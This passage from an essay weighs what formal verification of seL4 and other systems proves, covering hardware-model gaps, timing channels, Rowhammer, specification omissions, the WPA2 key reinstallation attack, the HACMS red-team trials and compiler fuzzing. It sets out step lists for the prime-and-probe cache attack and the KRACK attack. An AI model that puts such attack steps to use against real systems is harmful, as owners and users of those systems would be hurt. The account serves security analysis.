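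Heiser had written in March that verification rules out kernel crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions. That qualification mattered because the hardware model assumes that a cache operation cannot affect the kernel, and so leaves out the possibility of a fault. If the model had assumed that the operation is harmless *when the address is mapped*, the proof would presumably have stopped at the missing check, as the interlock proof stopped at step 4. The team could have expressed that condition, but without it the proof went through.

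The other fault that affected verified configurations involved PAR_EL1, a register where Arm processors put the result when privileged code asks them to translate an address. In hypervisor mode, each guest operating system needs its own copy, so the kernel has to save and restore the register when it switches between guests, but it did not do this properly. A guest could request a translation, be switched out before reading the result, and later read a value that another guest had left there. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel could also overwrite the register while handling a guest's fault. The error was in all earlier 32-bit versions and in 64-bit versions since 9.0.0. The Foundation rates it as medium, a limited loss of integrity, since ordinary programs cannot use the register. In principle, one guest could also use the register to send information to another, much like the channel Lyons found.

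The remaining fix was for a virtual-machine escape on 64-bit x86. Each guest has a monitor, a user-level program that manages it. A malicious monitor and a malicious guest, working together, could make the processor reject an attempt to enter the guest. The kernel then jumped to an address the attacker chose and ran the attacker's code with full privilege. A guest could not do this alone. The fault affected versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0, and only when support for 64-bit guests was switched on. Nobody has verified any configuration with that support. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had already fixed a kernel crash in much the same code, which also affected only unverified configurations.

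The escape is by far the worst of the three, but it is less clear evidence for verification than it seems. The routine that failed contains assembly, so a proof of that configuration might also have assumed that the routine was correct.

| Fault fixed in 16.0.0 | Verified configurations affected | Worst result | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache operation on an unmapped frame | yes, 32-bit Arm | system crash | assumed cache behaviour |
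| PAR_EL1 not switched correctly | yes, 32-bit and 64-bit Arm | wrong register value in a guest | assumed context switching |
| Failed entry to an x86-64 guest | no | attacker controls the kernel | unverified code |

These faults support the maintainers' claim in one respect, because each lay outside what the team had proved, and a reviewer can use the list to see roughly where to look. Reviewers do check those areas. In 2024, for example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noticed that the kernel was using TLB instructions written for the Cortex-A8 on the Cortex-A9, whose documentation does not include them. The instructions seem to have had no effect, and the maintainers removed them.

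But the list is easier to read than to check, because one sentence about cache management covers the behaviour of every cache instruction on every supported chip, in every state the page tables can be in. In 2024 the maintainers fixed a related crash on 64-bit Arm, where the kernel faulted when invalidating the cache for a page without write permission, but the crash on 32-bit Arm remained for another two years. The list is also an incomplete guide. The Foundation calls context switching a verification assumption in the release notes, but *What the Proofs Assume* never mentions it by that name, so a reader would have to guess that it belongs under "direct hardware accesses".

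Checking the hardware model is no quicker. Murray and van Oorschot examined a widely used formal model of the Armv7 instruction set, about 7,000 lines long. Arm's manual leaves the results of some instructions "UNKNOWN" and allows them to vary from moment to moment, but the model gives them one fixed value. One could therefore use the model to prove that such an instruction always returns the same result, which is false of real processors. Murray and van Oorschot judged the discrepancy harmless for the isolation proofs they were looking at, but they had to read the model closely to reach that judgement.

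### Timing channels, Spectre and Meltdown

A processor may follow its instruction set exactly and still leak secrets, because the instruction set does not specify how long anything takes. seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels because the verification does not model time, as Heiser, Klein and Murray explain in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019).

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard technique called *prime-and-probe*. It involves a Trojan, a program that has access to a secret and tries to leak it, and a spy that should not receive it.

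1. The spy reads enough of its own memory to fill the processor's data cache.
2. The Trojan runs and reads selected parts of its own memory, which push some of the spy's data out of the cache.
3. The spy reads its memory again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the Trojan used.

Branch predictors and the TLB can carry signals between two programs even when neither touches the other's memory, so the kernel has no forbidden access to block.

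The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, made this more serious because a non-malicious program can serve as the Trojan. Murray and van Oorschot give an example in which a program reads item `i` of an array only after checking that `i` is less than the array's length. To save time, the processor predicts the outcome of the check and may read beyond the end of the array before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the result, but the cache still shows which memory it read. A proof that the program never reads outside the array would be correct for the instruction set but misleading about what the cache can reveal.

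Meltdown, announced at the same time, exploited a different shortcut. On the affected processors, many of them from Intel, a program could start computing with data from kernel memory before the processor enforced the rule against reading it. The processor then cancelled the work but left a trace in the cache.

Neither attack alters memory, so the theorems about functional correctness and integrity can still hold on an affected machine, but the conclusion that secrets stay secret fails. This failure may not matter much for a controller that only has to avoid arming by mistake.

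### Time protection in 2026

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an operating system should protect timing as it already protects memory, and presents a prototype in seL4. In this design, programs in different security domains must never share hardware state that affects speed, so the kernel either divides that state between domains or resets it when switching from one to another.

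The kernel can divide the large outer caches between domains by *colouring*. A physical memory address determines which part of the cache can hold its data, so the kernel gives each domain memory that uses a separate part. It cannot divide the small caches and predictors inside the core this way, so it has to flush them. Flushing takes longer when the cache holds more modified data, and that delay could leak information, so the kernel waits until the longest possible flush would have finished. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel.

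Ge's tests showed that time protection works only as far as the hardware allows, which is not far enough on ordinary processors. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no way to flush many of the structures inside the core, and some had no way to switch them off. Trustworthy Systems says on its *Time Protection* project page that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware.

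The group's collaborators at ETH Zürich therefore changed the hardware, adding an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V core. The instruction resets all the hidden state in the core, then waits for a set time. Buckley and colleagues report that it increased the silicon area by 0.4 per cent and closed every known timing channel on that core. A newer RISC-V platform, Cheshire, combines `fence.t` with an outer cache that software can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately. A RISC-V task group is considering adding the instruction to the official instruction set.

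The proof that goes with this hardware avoids reasoning about clock cycles. Buckley and colleagues cannot know the exact order of memory accesses, because processors reorder them and manufacturers leave the details unspecified. They instead use *touched addresses*, meaning every location that a domain might access. If these always stay inside the domain's own share of memory, any order of access is safe. The hardware has to meet a written contract that specifies what it can divide and flush.

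Connecting this to the existing proofs has been difficult. The first plan was for the abstract specification to keep a running record of touched addresses. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported at the September 2026 seL4 summit that the record changed more than 125 times, while many existing proofs relied on nothing changing. After the team made some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained. The C code also touches addresses that the abstract specification does not mention, so refinement alone could not extend the result to the C code.

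The new plan gives each domain a fixed set of addresses and uses an invariant that no reference to a kernel object points outside that set. Sison says this removed the main cause of the breakages. In September, work was still in progress to prove the invariant across the abstract specification and extend the proof to the C code. The project had been on hold for lack of money until January 2025.

The planned theorem is also limited to one core without hyperthreading (two programs sharing a core at the same moment) and to domains that do not communicate at all. Even one-way communication can leak information backward. If domain S sends data to domain T through shared memory, T's reads alone can push some of S's data out of the outer cache, and S can detect the delay. Sison's group has implemented ways to prevent this leak but has not verified them. seL4 is therefore not yet proof that software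 can keep secrets from a program with a clock.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a more serious problem for premise 2, because it changes what is in memory. Ordinary RAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away, so the memory system restores it many times a second. A program that reads the same row of cells often enough between these refreshes can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to let an unprivileged program take control of a Linux machine.

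Murray and van Oorschot explain that proofs like seL4's implicitly assume a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer makes this false even on an undamaged computer, because a program can flip a bit in another cell using only permitted reads. If that bit is in the kernel's own data, none of the guarantees apply. Heiser accepts that under Rowhammer "all bets are off".

Designers of a small safety controller could avoid much of this. They could use static RAM, which doesn't store bits as leaking charge, and a simple processor without caches or speculation. They would also have no reason to run untrusted code alongside their own. seL4's assumptions are hardest to defend on complicated, shared machines, which are also where people most want a kernel like it.

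### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that the gap between model and machine can never close completely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof guarantees its conclusion only for things that satisfy its axioms.
2. "Program" can mean a text for an abstract machine or something that a physical machine executes, with physical causes and effects.
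3. An abstract machine satisfies the axioms because they define it, so a proof about a program on that machine is conclusive.
4. A physical machine satisfies the axioms only if it happens to behave that way. People can learn this only from observation, and observation never makes it certain.
5. No proof can therefore guarantee what a program will do on a physical machine.

Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, protested in a 1989 letter to the journal that Fetzer had badly misrepresented the aims of verification. In their view, he had refuted something that no competent researcher believed. John Dobson and Brian Randell replied that the field's public image did not match its private reality. Their point still held in February 2018, when Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or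 "bug free", although the project's FAQ explains why the proofs don't guarantee this.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, and Rowhammer illustrates premise 4 well. Like Fetzer, Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive statements about models from inductive statements about the world. They add that a hardware attack cannot refute a sound proof, because the proof is only about the model.

The better reply is that Fetzer's argument rules out certainty in all of engineering. Civil engineers use mathematics to predict how a bridge will behave, and people have good reason to drive over it even though nobody calls it "proved". Donnell's case for physical safety mechanisms has the same form, and it doesn't need certainty any more than the case for seL4 does. If Fetzer's argument disqualified seL4, it would also disqualify the strong link and the weak link.

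Comparing two uncertain claims requires weighing the assumptions behind each. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs. To conclude from fuzzing that a program is safe, we must assume that in use it will never reach a state the fuzzing missed, which is almost certainly false for any substantial program. The proof assumes that the cache instructions work as described, which may well be true, and an engineer can investigate it chip by chip.

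### Proving the processor as well

Another way to reply to Fetzer is to extend the proof to the processor's design. If people prove that the design implements the processor's instruction set, they need observation only for claims about the parts underneath. Researchers at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, linked proofs of a small compiler, an assembler and a microprocessor design in the late 1980s. In 2019 Andreas Lööw and colleagues connected a verified compiler to a verified processor called Silver.

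Andres Erbsen and colleagues went further in *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021). They built a light switch that responds to network packets, and used the Coq proof assistant to prove a single theorem about the application, the network driver, the compiler and a simple pipelined RISC-V processor. The theorem is about the signals exchanged between the processor and its attached devices. It establishes that the system switches the light only in response to a valid command, whatever packets arrive. The theorem doesn't need to assume that the processor executes instructions as the compiler expects. If the compiler's developers and the processor's designers had understood an instruction differently, their proofs would not have fitted together.

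This comes close to what premise 2 requires, because it derives a program's behaviour from the description of a circuit. It still assumes that unverified tools correctly turn that description into a configuration for a programmable chip, and that the chip carries it out. It also assumes that the network controller behaves as its specification says and that the memory keeps what the processor stores in it. Someone also has to decide whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

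The method takes a lot of work even at this scale, and the processor had none of the speculative execution that makes Spectre possible. In a 2024 successor, Erbsen and colleagues verified a small server that accepts authenticated commands over a network, including its cryptography. That proof covers the software down to its machine code but not the processor's circuit, so it again assumes that the processor works correctly.

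Nobody has produced a comparable result for seL4. The closest current work is at PlanV, a Munich company that is to verify the hardware implementation of `fence.t`. If it succeeds, one clause of the time-protection contract would be proved for a circuit design, but the proof would still assume that the rest of the processor works correctly.

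## Whether the specification captures what safety requires

If the processor behaves exactly as the hardware model describes, the refinement proof guarantees that the machine follows its specification. That makes the machine safe only if the specification describes safe behaviour. Premise 2 therefore raises a problem unrelated to hardware, because a program is right or wrong only in relation to what somebody wanted it to do.

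### Three separate claims

It is easy to run together three claims about a verified program:

- The code meets its specification.
- The specification has some stated property, for example that no program can change another's data without permission.
- That property is what safety needs.

Isabelle can check a proof that code meets a specification, because both are mathematical objects. It can also check a proof that the specification has a property, once someone has written that property in the same notation. It cannot check whether the property captures what safety requires, because that depends on fires, crews and what people want from the machine, which are not mathematical objects. An engineer could write these needs down formally, but someone would still have to judge whether the resulting property was the right one.

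Writing about seL4, Heiser concedes that nobody can ever prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because the expectation is "inherently informal". He thinks one can only get closer, by proving particular properties. De Millo and colleagues opened their 1979 attack on program proofs by quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser on the same difficulty. Rosser had been offered a precise definition meant to match his vague intuition, and he asked, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

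A proof assistant cannot show that a property is the one safety needs. The evidence for that is ordinary engineering evidence, which can be good or bad.

### Two gaps in the interlock's specification

The repaired two-key interlock passes its refinement proof. Its program receives information about a key only when that key turns, and its specification covers only runs in which both keys start unturned, key A turns once, and key B turns later.

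Suppose a technician leaves key A in the turned position and somebody later switches on the power. Key A doesn't move after that, so the program never starts timing or sets the `expired` flag. Three hours later a single operator turns key B, and the interlock arms because the flag is clear. The proof is correct for every run in the model, but the model doesn't include this one.

If the technician left both keys turned, some circuits would report each closed contact as a new turn at power-on. The program would then receive two turns in the same millisecond and arm immediately, with nobody in the room. This behaviour would meet the specification because a gap of zero is less than 5,000 ms.

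The specification also omits the requirement that arming the weapon take two people, which is why there are two keys. It refers only to keys and milliseconds. If the locks are four metres apart, someone who has both keys and walks at 1.5 metres per second can reach the second lock in under three seconds. The program cannot detect how many people turned the keys, but the designers could move the locks further apart or shorten the time limit. They could then argue that arming takes two people, provided that nobody can cover the distance in time or turn the far key with a pole.

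Hazard analysis is one of several ways to find such gaps. Engineers start from the unwanted event, here arming without two people's consent, and work backwards through anything that could cause it. An analyst will find the first gap in minutes by asking what position the keys might be in when the power comes on, and the second just as quickly by asking who holds them.

Proving further properties is of limited help in finding the gap. An engineer might try to prove that the interlock never arms unless both keys have turned since power-on. In the existing model that proof succeeds without exposing the gap, because both keys turn in every run that ends in arming. It fails only if the engineer first changes the model so that the keys can start in any position, and an engineer who thinks of doing that has nearly found the gap already. In *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, a Sandia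 talk, Mayo (2017) makes the general point that the guarantees cover only the requirements the developer explicitly encoded, so the developer has to describe the undesired behaviours in advance.

Reviewers who have worked with such keys might spot both omissions, if they can follow the specification. An interlock's specification is easy to follow, but a kernel's is much harder. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A simulation can try millions of timings, but its author decides what varies, and an author who assumes that the keys start unturned will start every run that way. Trials with real keys and operators do not depend on that assumption, but they can include only a few situations, and an unusual one may never come up.

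None of these methods can rule out an omission that nobody has thought of and no trial has exposed, because there is no complete list of relevant facts to check the specification against.

A specification can also be too strict. Mayo's example is a thermostat that must decide at fixed moments whether to apply a pulse of heat. Temperature varies continuously, and no physical device can be guaranteed to turn a continuous input into a yes or no by a deadline. Close to the threshold, the thermostat may apply half a pulse, so no real thermostat would satisfy a specification that required a full pulse or none. Mayo instead requires the temperature to stay within a range, chosen so that any amount of heat up to a full pulse is acceptable near the threshold. His group proved in Coq that the thermostat meets this requirement.

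### How seL4's security theorems check its specification

A reader of seL4's abstract specification could easily miss a combination of operations that lets a program write where it should not. The security theorems deal with this by comparing the specification with a much simpler description of what the kernel is for.

In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, the comparison starts from a *policy*, an abstract description of which components of a system may affect which others. The integrity theorem shows that each component can change only what the policy allows. A companion result, *authority confinement*, shows that components cannot gain authority beyond the policy by passing capabilities to each other. If the specification had included an operation that let a program pass on write access it did not have, the proof would have failed at that operation, even if the C code implemented it perfectly.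 According to Brecknell's *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (2022), the invariant proofs provide a more basic check, that the specification is consistent with itself.

Both results only limit what the kernel may do. A kernel that refused every request would satisfy them, so they address the "never" half of always/never but not the "always" half. The properties are also formal statements that people wrote, and a reader has to judge whether they express what "integrity" ought to mean. The theorems are useful as a check mainly because this is much easier than judging whether the full specification contains a loophole.

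The seL4 Foundation accepts that users may have expectations that none of the proved properties capture. In one example from seL4's list of known caveats, a system on Arm or x86 deletes one program's address space and reuses its identifier for another program, which the builder intends to keep separate. Any old page capabilities that the system has not revoked keep some authority over the new address space. The kernel does not revoke them automatically, so the builder must. The integrity theorem presumably still holds, since an accurate policy would include the leftover authority, but a builder who overlooks that authority is mistaken about what the system permits.

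### Why isolation is not a safety function

seL4 provides what Heiser calls "policy-free mechanisms" for controlling hardware, and decisions about how to use them belong to the programs on top. Suppose the interlock runs on seL4 beside a logging program and a network program for maintenance. The kernel can stop the network program from altering the interlock's memory. But nothing in the kernel's specification refers to keys or arming. If the interlock program decides to arm on key B alone, seL4 will deliver that command as correctly as any other.

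The designers therefore need specifications for the interlock program, for the driver that operates the arming output, and for the configuration, which must give only the interlock access to that driver. If an engineer mistakenly configures the logger to have access to the arming output, seL4's verified start-up program will grant it, because the program is proven to follow the configuration.

*seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* points out that the security theorem's assumptions amount to an unambiguous description of how to configure the kernel for a given policy. But in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, one of the leaders of the verification work, rejects the inference from "my system is built on a verified seL4 configuration" to "my system enforces isolation and is verified". She advises builders to design and initialise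 the system correctly and to verify its critical components.

Isolation reduces the number of components that need this treatment. If the logger cannot affect the interlock, nobody has to prove anything about the logger. Heiser reports that most components in an example system built on LionsOS, his group's operating system for seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code. Early attempts suggest that automated tools can verify such components separately, because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them. An interlock would be smaller still. The kernel's theorem is a useful premise in an argument that the interlock is safe, but the argument also needs premises about arming.

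### Smith and the moonrise

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that no proof could establish that a specification captures what people intend. His main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Officials doubted the warning because the station was new, international tension was fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

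According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War*, some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others a "sense of panic". *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* reports that the Canadian air marshal in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. A missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive.

Smith uses the moonrise incident to ask whether a proof would have helped, though he points out that nobody had proved the warning system correct. The radar had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. If the specification had called for an alarm in those circumstances, a program proved to meet it would have raised one.

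Smith explains that designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and every model must leave things out to be usable. But the machine acts in the real world, where the missing things may matter. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by the metal in them, so a cyclist may wait at a red light indefinitely. A correctness proof shows that the program and the specification agree, so it cannot detect something that the model left out of both. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

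He illustrates this with a program that must split a number C into factors A and B so that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then requires that neither factor be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both proofs were sound, but neither specification expressed what the programmer wanted. Ordinary objects are no easier to specify. A buyer's contract for a refrigerator may specify temperature, volume and power consumption, but the buyer also expects that it won't fling projectiles when the door opens. People fill in such conditions from common sense, which a proof assistant does not have.

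Smith's objection concerns the gap between the real world and the model of it that a program relies on, while Fetzer's concerns the gap between a program and the machine that runs it. A perfect processor would answer Fetzer's objection, but it would not prevent the error in Smith's example, in which a missile warning system mistook the rising moon for an attack.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied to Smith a decade later in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He agrees that requirements are the weak point, but denies that this is peculiar to computers or affects every system. Smith had said that little about human behaviour could be specified formally. Ladkin answers that a specification can be conditional, stating how the system will behave if the operators do their part. The interlock needs such a condition about the distance between its locks. Ladkin also distinguishes leaving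 something out from getting it wrong. The statement "my jacket is red" leaves out how the jacket buttons but is still true, whereas a model aircraft in a wind tunnel gets the aircraft's size wrong.

Ladkin is right that abstraction need not distort anything. For example, "Both keys turned within 5,000 ms" is exactly true or false of the real keys. But the interlock's specification failed because of what it left out, however accurate the rest was. Ladkin has a stronger argument against Smith's claim that proofs would not let us sleep more easily. A proof eliminates many ways for a system to fail, which leaves less to worry about even if the specification might still omit something like the moon.

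### A proved protocol and the attack on it

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the device and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. A separate proof covered CCMP, the method most of these networks use to encrypt data after the handshake. CCMP numbers the packets, and its security depends on a device never using the same number twice with the same key.

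Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, summarises the attack that he and Frank Piessens published in 2017:

1. The access point sends the third message. The device replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts sending encrypted packets.
2. An attacker positioned between them blocks the fourth message.
3. Having received no reply, the access point sends the third message again.
4. The device accepts it and installs the same key a second time, which resets the packet number.
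5. The device's next packets reuse numbers that it has already used with this key.

When two packets use the same key and number, CCMP combines both with the same stream of pseudorandom bits, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one can work out the contents of the other.

The attack contradicts neither proof. The attacker never learns the key and cannot pass as either party in the handshake. Vanhoef attributes the gap to the models, which did not specify when a device should install the key. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, but the handshake proof did not establish this, and nobody had combined the two proofs. The same fault can occur without an attacker if radio interference destroys the fourth handshake message.

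The Windows and iOS versions that Vanhoef tested resisted this form of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message. To prove that these versions followed the standard, their developers would have had to remove the behaviour that protected them.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect these attacks and proved that certain countermeasures prevent them. The standard has more than three thousand pages and many interacting mechanisms, but by then the attacks had shown researchers which details to include. Combining a kernel proof with a proof about an interlock risks the same kind of gap between the two. A single theorem about all the parts, like the one for Erbsen's light switch, avoids that gap.

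### Requirements for physical devices

Weapon hardware needs a good specification just as software does, and weapon designers have left things out of their requirements. The 28-volt motor switch worked as designed, but its requirement took no account of the bomber's other wiring. A strong link opens whenever it receives the correct signal, so, like the interlock, it cannot detect whether one person or two sent it. The Walske criteria cover malfunctioning components but not a signal sent by mistake.

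The strong link has a far simpler requirement than a kernel, stated in one sentence: "No energy passes without this signal." Electrical detonators cannot fire without energy, so physics supports the step from this property to safety, whereas seL4's isolation property needs a further argument about what the isolated programs do. The requirement's writer also doesn't have to list the accidents it covers.

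A strong link is also easier to specify because it has to recognise only its unique signal. Its designers avoided most of Smith's problem by giving it almost nothing to interpret. The Thule radar, by contrast, had to distinguish an attack from everything else that might appear over the horizon, which nobody could list in full.

Even this sentence is incomplete, since energy might go around the link if the barrier failed. But a requirement this short has few enough gaps that engineers can look for them one at a time.

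Software can have a requirement just as narrow, such as "the output stays off until the program has received this pattern, in order, since power-on". Ladkin similarly counted as provable some "boring" systems "whose specifications contain only safety properties", meaning requirements that something bad never happens. A proof could cover every sequence of inputs to such a program, and a weapon designer with no background in software could judge whether the requirement was the right one. The requirement is still harder to meet with a processor than with a mechanical switch, because the output has to stay off even while the processor is burning.

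## What happened when verified systems were tested and used

A proof can rest on false assumptions or on a specification that omits something important, often without anyone noticing. Tests and ordinary use can expose such mistakes. Several groups have attacked verified systems or searched them for bugs, and nearly all the flaws they found were outside the parts that had been proved.

### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

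The best-known tests were part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran until 2017. One of its teams rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a safety pilot. The team included Boeing, Rockwell Collins, Galois, the University of Minnesota and the group behind seL4. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* gives the cost as US$18 million over four and a half years.

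The attackers, known as the Red Team, were professional penetration testers from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). They had the source code and all the design documents. Attacking the original software first, they easily took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. They also broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. They could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

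The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, with new attacks in each. The table is based on *The HACMS program* (2017), by the programme's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards.

| Phase | Main changes to the software | Attackers' starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quadcopter code rewritten, messages authenticated | radio link, for six weeks | no break-in |
| 2 | seL4 on both aircraft's mission computers | radio link and full control of a Linux partition, for six weeks | no break-in, no escape from the partition |
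| 3 | flight computers upgraded, limits on where the aircraft may fly | infected maintenance device and camera software on board | helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

For Phase 1, the team rewrote much of the quadcopter's code in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the aircraft would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The quadcopter did not run seL4 in that phase.

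Phase 2 tested seL4 more directly. Each aircraft now had a flight computer, which kept it stable, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and handled the camera. On the mission computer, seL4 separated the security-critical code from a partition running Linux and the camera software. Commands could reach the flight computer only through a small component that authenticated them. The Red Team received administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. During one flight, the team used that access to destroy the quadcopter's camera application, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

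*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the final helicopter flight, in Arizona in February 2017. A virus entered from a USB stick supposedly left in during maintenance, and rogue camera software tried to send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The safety pilot on board did not touch the controls.

In its final report, the Red Team said it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed, and it called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins went further, telling the press that his team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*).

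The proofs did not cover the whole aircraft. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, and the team relied on the mission computer to isolate it from outside contact. The Ivory language prevents memory errors but does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. The argument linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was also informal.

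The rules excluded physical attacks, faulty hardware and radio jamming. The team also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even a command to crash. Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defence against someone who had taken over such a user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model as a threat both to the HACMS approach and to drones that rely only on runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks the drone's behaviour during flight.

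Comparing the original and rebuilt aircraft cannot show how much the proofs contributed, because the team changed many things at once and nobody rebuilt a third aircraft with equal care but no formal methods. For example, the hobby quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, and ordinary authentication would have stopped the simplest hijacking without any proof. Phase 2 is better evidence about seL4, because the attackers began inside the machine and still could not get past the kernel. Skilled people with the source code failed for six weeks, which suggests that the isolation was hard to break but does not establish the isolation theorem's conclusion that no program can break it.

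The tests may also have found more flaws than the managers' account suggests. DARPA (2025) writes that the tests identified weaknesses and vulnerabilities that could be fixed before deployment.

In August 2021, DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, to try to take over the quadcopter. Participants could alter the camera software however they liked, and had to reach the flight controls from there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* quotes the programme manager, Ray Richards, as saying that none succeeded. DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly, in line with safety regulations. The magazine does not report how many people tried or for how long, so the result adds little to the evidence from the Red Team's six weeks.

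### Random testing of compilers

Compilers allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can run the same tests on verified and unverified ones. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, a C compiler, and proved in Coq that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside GCC, LLVM and several commercial compilers.

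The researchers built a tool called Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority usually showed which. Generating suitable programs was difficult because Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour listed in the C standard, such as following a null pointer. A compiler may produce anything for a program with undefined behaviour, so differing outputs would not show that a compiler was wrong.

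In three years the group reported 325 compiler bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler the group tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

CompCert was no exception at first. It mistranslated this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
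}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert produced code that returned 0 because the compiler failed to treat the comparison as signed. The group found five more bugs like this one, all in the front end, the compiler's first stage, which Leroy had not verified.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction has a 16-bit field for an offset, which cannot hold a number below −32,768. The model did not include that limit, so the proof succeeded even though CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, caught the error. Similarly, seL4's hardware model left out the cache fault fixed in July 2026.

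The group found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the stage that improves the program before the compiler generates instructions for a particular processor. It found such bugs in every other compiler it tested, and 49 of the 79 GCC bugs were in that stage. By early 2011, Leroy had extended the proof to cover more of the front end in CompCert's development version. That version was the only compiler in which the group could not find wrong-code bugs, despite using about six years of processor time.

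Part of the difference may come from CompCert attempting fewer optimisations, which gives it fewer chances to get one wrong. Fisher and colleagues reported that its compiled code ran 12 per cent slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting. Csmith never generated programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the tests did not check how compilers handle them. John Regehr, one of the group, later wrote on his blog that CompCert still needed scrutiny, and that anyone who wants confidence in it must either check its formal descriptions of C and the processor or keep comparing it with other compilers.

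### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a set of computers that cooperate over a network, for instance to keep copies of the same data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others gave users wrong results.

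The bugs in the verified distributed systems were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Faria (2017), in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the paper's finding that there were no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. The researchers had looked specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Unverified distributed systems had many such bugs.

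Class notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* describe one way a specification can fall short. If a network delivers the same request twice and the specification doesn't require the system to carry it out at most once, a verified bank server could debit an account twice without violating anything its developers had proved.

Jones (2017) objected in the same thread that the paper should have compared verified systems with systems whose developers had spent the same resources on other ways of finding faults. That would be the right experiment for someone deciding how to spend a software budget. It matters less for the sceptical thesis about software, which concerns whether anyone can establish what a program does, however much they spend.

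The 16 bugs are a more serious problem for a safety claim, because a crash caused by the shim layer stops a server just as completely as one caused by the protocol. Anyone making a claim about a whole device also has to account for the unproved parts, by testing them, making them very small or extending the proof.

### Proof or careful design

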